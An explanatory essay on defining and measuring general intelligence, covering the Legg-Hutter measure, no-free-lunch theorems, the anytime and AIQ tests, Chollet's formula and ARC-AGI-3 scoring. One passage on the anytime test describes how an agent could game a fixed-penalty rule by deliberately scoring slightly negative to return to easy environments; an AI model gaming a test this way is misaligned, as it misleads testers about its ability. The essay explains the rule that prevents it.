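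Leike and Hutter's proof starts from any rule of behavior that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". They then describe an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent breaks the rule even once, it never gets any reward again, an outcome they call "hell". They choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it receives nearly all the weight.

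While an AIXI that uses this machine obeys, the threatening environment and the usual mixture predict exactly the same observations, so no amount of experience makes the threat less likely. AIXI can test the threat only by breaking the rule. If the threat starts out 100 times as probable as the usual mixture, breaking the rule can bring an expected reward of at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. AIXI therefore goes on doing nothing if it expects any more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this initial weighting a dogmatic prior.

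The same construction can make AIXI perform badly on simple tasks. Suppose an agent has to predict a string of zeros and ones and earns a reward for each correct digit. If the dogma is to follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, AIXI does worse than it would by guessing at random.

These agents fail because of the probabilities they start with, but a tester can also make an agent fail by changing the measure. Once the tester knows an ordinary AIXI's first action, they can choose a reference machine that gives almost all the weight to an environment where that action leads to hell and any other leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as we like to the maximum.

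Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Accepting only machines that need short translators to and from an ordinary machine might not exclude the machine with the dogmatic prior above. It can imitate the ordinary machine with seven extra bits, and the translator in the other direction can also be fairly short if the dogma is as simple as "do nothing". Someone would also have to choose the ordinary machine first. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by calculating which ones others imitate most easily, but found that the calculation never converges on an answer.

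Leike and Hutter proved that the formula doesn't fix a ranking until someone chooses a machine. They did not prove that sensible choices of machine would rank the agents people actually build differently, and the earlier remark about simple agents suggests that the rankings may often be the same. A tester could investigate this by calculating approximate scores with several machines.

Another result from Leike and Hutter bears directly on agent C. No agent does at least as well as a different agent in every computable environment and better in at least one. If two agents behave differently, there is some history after which one turns left and the other turns right. A simple computable environment can reproduce that history and then give full reward forever for turning left and nothing for turning right. Another can do the opposite. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment,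 and for each there is a choice of weights that favours it.

Agent C's lead is safe because the class contained only three environments. This is a good reason to choose the environment class carefully instead of making it as large as possible. Leaving out perverse environments, such as one that punishes an agent forever for a single harmless move, can settle comparisons that no one could settle over the full class. But the tester then has to say what makes an environment perverse.

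In his most recent approach, Hutter accepts the dependence and tries to make it less arbitrary. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any set of probabilities can be described as a preference for simplicity, since we can always invent a language that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever we consider most likely. They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", meaning all the information someone already has.

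For example, the shortest description of *Hamlet* for someone who has never come across the play is a compressed copy of the whole text. Someone who knows it by heart, or knows where to find it, needs only the words "Text of *Hamlet*". On this approach, *Hamlet* has a definite complexity only relative to a vantage point.

Ebtekar and colleagues developed the idea for prediction and showed that an algorithm can outperform theirs only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. A tester could use the same idea to justify a reference machine for the 2007 formula by describing what people know at the time of the test, which is much better than picking a machine at random. Testers who know different things would use different weights, so their scores would still be relative to a choice, but they could state that choice and argue about it.

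### No free lunch

Discussions of general intelligence often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. The theorem is about search algorithms, which look for a good input to a function by trying inputs one at a time. All such algorithms "perform equally well", as *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) puts it, when we average their results over all possible functions from one finite set to another, giving each function the same weight.

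A similar result holds for learning. Suppose a program sees the first digit of a two-digit sequence and has to predict the second. If each digit is 0 or 1, there are four possible sequences: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Predicting the same digit again works for 00 and 11, and predicting the other digit works for 01 and 10. Every strategy, including these two, is right in two cases out of four. But if 00 and 11 have a probability of 0.4 each and the other two sequences 0.1 each, a program that predicts the same digit again is right 80% of the time.

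Ebtekar and colleagues give a general version. Suppose a function has *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and we have seen its output for *m* of the inputs. Then *k*^(*n* − *m*) functions fit what we have seen. For any unseen input, each possible output comes from *k*^(*n* − *m* − 1) of these functions. So unless we favour some functions over others, the data give us no reason to expect one output rather than another.

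In one example there are 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18, and the function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it also turns 0 into 0, but only about 15 quintillion of the roughly 288 quintillion functions that fit the data do so. If we count in a circle, so that 18 is followed by 0, the function *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) matches all three observations but turns 0 into 9.

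Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning from experience which kinds of function to expect is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Imagine an endless population of creatures, each with its own fixed function. Each day brings a number, and only the creatures whose function returns that same number survive. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. All the survivors are now perfectly adapted to everything that has happened. But if the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will survive a new number on day four.

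This example complicates attempts to infer intelligence from a record of successful adaptation. Past success predicts future success only if the starting population, or the world, favours some patterns over others. Real evolution didn't start from an even mixture of all functions. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules can form simple computing mechanisms more easily than complicated ones, so evolution was biased towards simplicity from the beginning.

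Because of the even average, the theorem also has less practical force than people sometimes suppose. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint use a sharper version of the theorem, in which every algorithm does equally well over a set of equally likely functions only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the outputs of any function in the set among its inputs always gives another function in the set. Real landscapes don't have this property, because nearby points usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would produce a jagged surface unlike any landscape. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

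Evidence about data supports giving some environments more weight than others. Almost all possible datasets are noise that no program can compress much. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that real datasets, by contrast, are highly compressible, and finds that modern neural networks are also biased toward patterns of low complexity. This helps explain how one kind of network can learn many different things, since real problems resemble each other and the networks suit what they have in common.

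However, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that knowing some functions are more likely than others isn't enough to choose an algorithm. We have to know which functions are more likely and check that the algorithm suits them. An algorithm that does particularly well on one set of functions still does correspondingly badly on all the others.

The theorem rules out general intelligence only if that means beating chance on an even average over every conceivable function. It leaves open whether one agent could do well at everything people care about, or even in every environment that occurs in nature, because these are a tiny and very unusual part of all conceivable functions. It also does not apply directly to Legg and Hutter's measure, which weights environments unequally so that good learners can outscore bad ones.

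Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws the same lesson for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines an agent's generality as its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, under stated limits on time, memory and other resources. He argues that without a distribution, claims that a system has general intelligence are undefined rather than false, and that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as AGI.

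Shifting a small share of the weight between tasks has little effect on the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the weight to other tasks can change the average by no more than 0.01. A verdict can still flip when it depends on a threshold. If a system needs an average of 0.95 to qualify and gets exactly 0.95, moving a little weight to tasks it fails will disqualify it, even though its score barely changes. Small changes to many tasks at once, such as rewording every question, can lower the score much more, and a tester would have to measure that effect.

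### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether people have general intelligence. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, dismissed the concept on a podcast. Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

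LeCun thinks that people mistake their own specialised abilities for general intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes human intelligence as "what evolution found was useful for our species to survive". His favourite evidence is that a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. He doesn't doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he objects to calling that general intelligence.

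*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) argues that people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. Humans also can't navigate by echolocation, as some animals do. Goldfeder and colleagues think we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

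Chess is a well-chosen example because people invented the game, have studied it for centuries and care a great deal about winning, so they have good reason to master it. If people are so limited at a game they designed, they may be even worse at tasks that nobody has thought of.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical implication of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. By generality he means that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains and large AI models to be approximations of Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. In response to LeCun's point that humans are poor chess players, Hassabis argued that humans invented chess, along with science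 and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

This last argument gives LeCun's side the most trouble. If evolution had made people good only at the tasks that kept their ancestors alive, it would be hard to explain why they can learn to design aircraft. Some of the credit belongs to books, tools and large organisations, but people invented those too. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is close to what many people mean by general.

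Each side also has an argument that is weaker than it seems. The appeal to Turing machines sets too low a standard, because even a cheap computer with enough memory can run any program it is given. The hard part is finding the right program. Allowing "enough time" doesn't help much either, since, as Legg and Hutter remark, a system might eventually solve a difficult problem just by trying a vast number of possible solutions, which need not take much intelligence.

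Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar objection in their reply to Hassabis, but it sets too high a standard. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. The same is true of every finite system, including the best chess computer, and most of the functions that people can't represent are noise that no one would want to learn. The chess gadget is much better evidence of human limits than the number of possible functions is.

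Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no free lunch theorem against Legg and Hutter's definition, which they call infeasible because it covers everything computable. They argue that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would give each task next to nothing. This would be a serious problem if the tasks had nothing in common, but someone who learns to count can use it in cooking, trade and astronomy without learning it again for each. An agent also doesn't have to do well in every environment to earn a score on the universal measure, which gives very little weight to most of them. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of generality with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which emphasizes how quickly a system learns.

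The two sides disagree in large part because they choose different environment classes and criteria. LeCun's side measures how well people perform, with the resources they actually have, over a class that includes many things people can't do. Hassabis considers what a system could learn with more time and memory. People can play chess poorly compared with machines and yet learn a remarkably broad range of things compared with other animals, so both sides could be right about the facts and still disagree about the word "general".

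A related factual question is how well people learn tasks that neither evolution nor human culture has prepared them for. To investigate it, a tester would need to pick tasks by a rule that ignores what people find natural or interesting, then give people and machines the same chance to learn them. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might do less well than we expect. They noted that much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, and wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might outscore a person. They thought this would be difficult to know without experiments.

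## Tests built from the universal measure

Around 2010, two groups of researchers made such experiments possible by turning Legg and Hutter's formula into working tests. Both replaced its infinite sum with a finite number of environments that an agent could complete in a reasonable time.

### The anytime test

The computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe wanted a single test for apes, people and programs of any ability or speed. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have a score. The score becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

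Drawing environments at random with the formula's weights would not have worked well. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) point out in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of four bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. An agent that was brilliant at hard problems but careless with trivial ones would therefore score poorly.

Many environments would also be useless for comparing agents. For example, one that always gives the same reward gives every agent the same score. So Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit only reward-sensitive environments, meaning that at every point at least two courses of action lead to different rewards within a set number of steps. An agent can still make an irreversible mistake, as long as its later actions continue to affect its rewards. This condition excludes the "hell" in Leike and Hutter's proofs. It also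 excludes draughts, because a player can reach a position where every move loses. Draughts would qualify if losing in 45 moves scored higher than losing in 25.

The environments must also be balanced, meaning that rewards run from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random averages zero. In one of their examples, a robot faces three cups, each with its own button. One cup holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. The reward is 1 for pressing the white ball's button, −1 for the black ball's, and 0 for the empty cup's. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in the first cup in two of them, and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, and robots that always press the second or the third average −1/4. A robot that presses at random averages zero, while one that looks for the white ball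 gets 1 every time. Without balancing, a fast agent could build up a high score just by pressing buttons.

They measure an environment's complexity by adding the length of its program to the logarithm of the longest time the environment takes to respond. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this sum can be calculated if the tester limits the number of steps.

The test starts at complexity level 1, with a time limit of perhaps a microsecond. In each round, the agent enters an environment it hasn't met before, and the algorithm records its average reward *R*. If the current level is *ξ*, the next level is *ξ* + *ξR*/2. An agent at level 4 that averages 0.5 moves up to level 5, and one that averages −0.5 drops to level 3. The time limit grows by half after every round, and the final score is the average of all the rewards.

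Making the change in level proportional to the reward prevents a form of cheating. If any negative reward lowered the level by a fixed amount, an agent could earn nearly 1 in an easy environment, deliberately score −0.01 in the next to return to the easy ones, and repeat this forever. Under the proportional rule, the agent can return to easy environments only by accepting large negative rewards.

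The time limit penalizes slow agents. If it starts at a microsecond, it doesn't reach one second until about the thirty-fifth round. A twenty-minute test has only about fifty rounds, so someone who needs a second for each move would score zero in roughly the first 35 and could not average much more than 0.3, even with perfect play afterwards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended speed to count for more in short tests. They also offer a version that counts steps instead of time, and suggest using both versions to distinguish a slow agent from one that is not very able. The tester still has to decide whether a slow agent that finds the right answer is less intelligent than a fast one.

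### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Joel Veness stayed closer to the original formula in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The formula gives a 10-bit program a weight of 1/1,024, which is also the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. So they generated programs at random, let each agent interact with them, and averaged the rewards. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

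Short programs are sampled more often, so the average needs no further weighting. The method also doesn't require finding the shortest program for each environment. An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-test, required running more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. However, Legg and Veness know only the length of one program that produces each environment, not the environment's true complexity.

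Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine. BF is a tiny programming language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing the numbers on it, reading, writing and looping. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol. At each step, the agent's action goes onto the input tape and the program runs. The first symbol it writes is the reward, and the next is the observation. An extra bit determines whether to reverse the sign of every reward. They ran each program both ways, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

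They compared six agents. With episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents came out in this order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations |
| Q(0) | Keeps a table estimating the value of each action in each situation (the basic form of Q-learning) |
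| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Builds a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures (an approximation of AIXI) |

Legg and Veness expected this order. But on shorter episodes MC-AIXI ranked lower, because its complex model takes longer to learn, and their first attempts to fix this failed. The other agents kept the same order. So giving agents less time to learn can change how the most sophisticated one ranks, even with the same reference machine and environments.

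Legg and Veness found that the results were otherwise fairly robust. Changing the number of symbols, or swapping the reward and observation on the tape, made no qualitative difference. They were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried, but admitted that this was just one data point. Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. The simpler agents' results corresponded well with the originals, but MC-AIXI's values differed. Contrary to the original report, changing the number of available actions also had some effect. Vadinský judged the test reliable but thought it might not be complex enough, because it found only small differences between agents.

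Getting the expected order is some evidence for the test, but Legg and Veness compared only programs, not people, and several of the programs were refinements of one another. They looked through some of the environment programs and found the very short ones uninteresting and many of those around 30 symbols long "quite incomprehensible", so a person taking the test might have trouble with both.

### Twenty people and a Q-learning program

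Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, with Javier Insa-Cabrera and other colleagues, compared people with a program. In his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), Insa-Cabrera stated in advance that the test would succeed if the difference in scores between people and the program matched the expected difference in their real intelligence.

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a simplified version of the anytime test. The difficulty didn't adjust to the agent, speed didn't count, and the environments came from a narrower class than the theory called for. Each environment was a small network of cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around it, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The agent had to work out which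 character was which, predict where Good would go next, and follow it.

The participants were 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that did not reveal which agent was Evil. Each did seven exercises, which grew from three cells and 20 steps to nine cells and 80 steps, 350 steps in total. The Q-learning program then did the same exercises as each participant.

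People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, with standard deviations of 0.150 and 0.122. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither did clearly better at any size of network. Both did worse as the patterns of Good and Evil became more complex, with correlations between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. The exercises therefore got harder roughly as the theory predicted.

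The similar scores of the human participants and Q-learning counted against the tests because nobody involved believed that the two were similarly intelligent. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues write that they do not consider Q-learning "very intelligent". It is a program that updates a table of numbers, and it could not have read the instructions that the participants received. The researchers concluded that the tests were not general enough, although they acknowledged that they could not prove this conclusively.

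Someone could instead accept the result as evidence that people are less general than they think, a view LeCun holds. This is reasonable for the task of following Good around a network of nine cells. Extending it to intelligence in general would require much more evidence than this experiment, since the same people can also teach a class or write a Q-learning program.

### What might have gone wrong

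The sample was small, and more participants of the same kind might have revealed a slight human advantage on these exercises, but probably not a large one. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning to a lead of about 0.05 for people.

Longer and harder exercises might have given a different result, since both averages were much closer to a random player's score of 0 than to the maximum of 1. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted that such exercises would help people. Participants had already found some of the complex patterns very difficult, and extra time might have increased Q-learning's lead because it usually needs many steps to learn.

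The researchers also tuned the program beforehand. They tried 400 combinations of settings, running each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, and kept the best. That amounts to four billion steps on similar environments, while the participants started with only the instructions. People could remember earlier exercises, while the program began each one with an empty table, but the earlier exercises contained little that people could reuse.

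The researchers mainly blamed the choice of environments. A distribution that favours short programs mostly produces very simple patterns, and they argued that even its complex environments allow no rich interaction. They wanted to give more weight to environments where agents build on what they have already learned, deal with other agents, and get a response to what they do. Legg and Veness similarly suspected that the result arose because the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people.

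A year later, *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) added that the environments contained no noise and were small enough for Q-learning's table to cover. Good and Evil never reacted to the player. The researchers had made many of these choices on purpose, to keep the environments simple and so that they could calculate their complexity, but the choices also made the test easier for a simple program.

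They had seen a related problem before. The C-test asked people to continue series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and their scores correlated highly with their results on an IQ test. But in 2003 Dowe and P. Sanghi showed that a relatively simple program could do reasonably well on IQ tests. Doing well on such puzzles can be a good sign of wider ability in people, who tend to use the same abilities for many other things, but not in a program built for puzzles.

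Adding social environments and prior knowledge would probably help people, but if testers keep changing the environments until people win, the result only confirms what they already believed. They need an independent reason for each change. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already mentioned reasons for including other agents. They cited a comparison of children with chimpanzees and orangutans, in which children and chimpanzees had very similar skills for dealing with the physical world, but children were better than either ape at dealing with the social world. They also argued that any intelligent animal must have evolved among other creatures that compete and cooperate with it.

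This is a good reason to include social tasks in a test for animals. It is weaker for programs, which didn't evolve that way, and basing the weights on natural history gives up some of the neutrality between species that made the universal measure attractive. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues warned that giving more weight to knowledge could turn the test into a quiz that rewards knowledge and hardly measures how well an agent learns.

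### Later versions

The researchers acted on their diagnosis. The anYnt project's page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, covers work funded until the end of 2011 and lists a paper on a more realistic "Darwin-Wallace" distribution of environments and another on experiments with competition and cooperation.

Researchers have also continued to build tests on the same mathematics. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues apply a test based on compression and prediction to leading AI models. They present it as an advantage that the test does not depend on human questions or expected answers. The anytime test is now mostly mentioned as one proposal among many. After the head of Nvidia declared in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence had arrived, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) included the anytime test in a list of proposed tests and remarked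 that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The scores that the paper highlights for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from other tests, including mathematics problems, computer tasks and unfamiliar games.

Insa-Cabrera's team specified every cell, move and reward exactly, but their test still failed to separate people from a program that nobody considered equally intelligent. The team recognised the failure only because they already firmly believed that the people were more intelligent. Someone comparing two new AI models often has no such prior belief, and could easily mistake a similar failure for evidence that the models are equally intelligent.

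## Prior knowledge, experience and the speed of learning

The Q-learning program had far more preparation than the twenty people it matched, but the average rewards didn't show this. We can't tell learning from stored skill by success alone. Suppose two people each solve a sliding-tile puzzle in thirty moves. One has never seen such a puzzle and works it out, while the other memorised the moves the night before. If the tester rearranges the tiles, the first person will probably solve it again and the second will be stuck. But a program can store the right moves for millions of arrangements, and so pass many such checks without working anything out.

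### Chollet's formula

Chollet wanted to measure how well a system works things out, so his 2019 definition weighs the skills a system gains against its priors and experience. The definition also includes scope and generalisation difficulty. Scope is the set of tasks over which the tester measures efficiency, and some tasks can count for more than others. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice, so a spelling test on words the class has just copied out has almost no generalisation difficulty.

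The full formula averages over many possible courses of practice and fixes in advance how well the system has to perform. For a single course of practice it comes down to this:

Intelligence = the average over all tasks of *v* × *G* / (*P* + *E*)

Here *v* is the value the tester puts on the task. The other three letters are shares of the information in the simplest adequate solution. Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, measures this information by program length. *P* is the share the system had at the start, *E* is the share that practice added, and *G* is the share missing from the simplest solution to the practice cases.

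Suppose the shortest adequate strategy for an unfamiliar card game takes 100 bits to write down. Two programs practise on the same games and then play equally well against new opponents. The simplest strategy that fits the practice games lacks 40 of the 100 bits, so *G* is 0.4. Program A's developers had built in 60 bits, and it got another 20 from practice. Program B started with 10 bits and got 30 from practice. With *v* at 1, program A scores 0.4/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5 and program B scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1. By this measure B is twice as intelligent as A, although they play equally well.

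If the practice games had contained the whole strategy, *G* would be 0 and both programs would score 0, however well they played. Chollet intended this, because a system that only repeats what it practised has not shown that it can handle anything new.

Nobody can calculate these shares exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Testers have to control them by other means, such as choosing tasks for which everyone has similar priors.

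*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. A doctor who recognises a rare disease at a glance may learn nothing from the case, but most people would still call the diagnosis intelligent. Chollet can answer that the doctor used intelligence years ago to acquire the skill. That seems right to me as an account of where the skill came from, though a patient choosing a doctor would reasonably care more about the skill than about how the doctor acquired it.

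### Wang's definition

The dialogue also raises the question of what "efficiency" means. Chollet's formula covers only information and leaves out time, computing power and energy. Pei Wang's 1995 definition makes limits on such resources central through its condition of insufficient knowledge and resources.

*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains this lack as three conditions. The system is finite, so it has too little memory and time to process everything. It is open, so it may meet tasks that nobody prepared it for. It works in real time, so one task can interrupt another. A nurse in a busy emergency department works under all three. New patients arrive during an examination, some have symptoms the nurse has never seen, and there is no time to look everything up.

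Wang and Chollet both deny that a table of stored answers is intelligent, but for different reasons. Chollet counts the table's contents as priors, which lower the score. Wang requires an intelligent system to work with insufficient knowledge, and a system that already has all the answers it needs doesn't do that. Wang's definition also excludes AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, because it needs unlimited computing power.

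Wang's definition is harder to turn into a number. *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) describes it as suitable for recognising intelligence and comparing rough amounts of it, but problematic for quantifying it. Since Wang is more concerned with effort than with outcome, a tester would have to compare what a system did with the best anyone could have done with the same memory, time and knowledge. Nobody knows what that best would be for the nurse or for a large AI model.

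### Does training count against a model?

Chollet's formula gives a score only after someone has decided where a system's history begins. It is hard to choose that point for a language model, a program that learns from text to predict what comes next. Before its first test, the model has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

All of this training belongs to the model's priors if priors are whatever a system knows when the test begins. It counts as experience if we take the system to be the blank network that existed before training, since that network got its skills from data. One could also compare training to evolution. People inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, and examiners don't usually lower people's scores to account for this inheritance.

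The card game shows how much the answer matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that of the 100 bits in the strategy, the blank network had 5, training supplied 65, and practice at the game supplied 10. A person inherited 30 bits, learned 20 in life before the test, and got 10 from practice.

| How the tester treats training | Model | Person | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As priors | 0.4/(0.70 + 0.10) = 0.5 | 0.4/(0.50 + 0.10) = 0.67 | Person |
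| As experience | 0.1/(0.05 + 0.75) = 0.125 | 0.3/(0.30 + 0.30) = 0.5 | Person |
| As evolution, which doesn't count | 0.4/0.10 = 4 | 0.4/(0.20 + 0.10) = 1.33 | Model |

Counting the training text as experience instead of priors lowers the top of the fraction, because the test then goes less far beyond what the model has practiced. In this example, the model's *G* falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The person's *G* also falls, to 0.3, because the tester now counts earlier life as practice too. The bottom of the fraction stays the same, because the formula adds priors and experience together.

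If the tester treats the model's training as equivalent to evolution and therefore ignores it, the model scores higher than the person, but only because the person's upbringing still counts. If the tester ignores upbringing too, both score 4.

The comparison with evolution is the least convincing of the three for models that learn from human writing, because their training text may contain chess manuals or past exam papers, and human evolution involved nothing similar. The choice between the other two answers depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between finished models does not need to assess the untrained networks and can treat training as priors. A researcher comparing two training methods needs to count it as experience, because the aim is to find out which method gets more from the same data.

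### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of these difficulties by using tasks for which all players should have similar priors. It is a set of 135 computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and lets the player discover how the game works. Later levels combine what the player has learned, so a lucky guess on the first level is little help with them.

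The designers let the games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked for games that were too alike. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs together.

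ARC Prize measures efficiency by the number of moves players need the first time they play a game. The count excludes a model's reasoning between moves and its use of tools. The foundation acknowledges that it could have measured data, time, computation or risk, and calls its choice to use moves to represent them all "opinionated".

Counting moves penalises an agent that tries moves blindly until something works, but not one that considers a million possibilities before each move. The games also advance only when the player moves, so they don't test Wang's condition of working in real time. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* makes limited energy, time and memory part of its definition of intelligence, which would require a different count.

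### The human baseline

To find out how many moves people need, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games in a San Francisco testing centre. The technical report counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458. Participants had 90 minutes, one attempt at each game and no instructions. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

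ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people as a group, but individual players often failed. For the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, ARC Prize's published results add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so players who got stuck don't affect it. When an even number of people complete a level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values. Only two of twelve players finished the last level of the game code-named sp80, so the baseline for that level is the number of moves made by the less efficient of the two.

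A different rule would give a different human standard. *VISTA* (2026) compares models with people on several sets of games, and for one set, AI GameStore, it uses the median score of everyone who played. Under that rule, the human standard for many ARC-AGI-3 games would be the score of a player who never finished.

The players also had little reason to save moves. They earned $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they took, and a faster player could try more games in the session. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. People might well have used fewer moves if ARC Prize had paid them to.

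### From moves to a score

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the agent completes it in *a* moves, then:

Level score = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many scores 0.01. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. (The equation in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

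The score for a game is a weighted average in which level one has a weight of 1, level two a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40 moves. An agent completes the first four in 10, 10, 40 and 30 moves and gets stuck on the last. Its level scores are 1, 1.15, 0.25, 1 and 0, and its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1.15 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 0)/15 = 53.7%

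A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 66.7%. The overall score is the average of all the game scores.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize inefficient play more heavily. Without squaring, the agent above would score 58.7%. The foundation has changed two other parts of the rule, which originally used the second-best human as the baseline and capped the score for each level at 1. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest move count impossible to achieve. The cap also meant that a player who beat the baseline on nearly every level could still finish below 100% because of one poor level. Both changes are sensible, and ARC Prize reports that they raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

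### Fewer moves than people

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from two slightly later models, which also scored below 1%.

The models often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. Prior knowledge made them slower, which Chollet's formula doesn't handle well because it counts only information that helps with the solution. In another game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves with a mistaken idea of what clicking did. The idea happened to work there but failed on the second level, where Opus kept using it. The first level alone would have suggested that Opus had learned the game.

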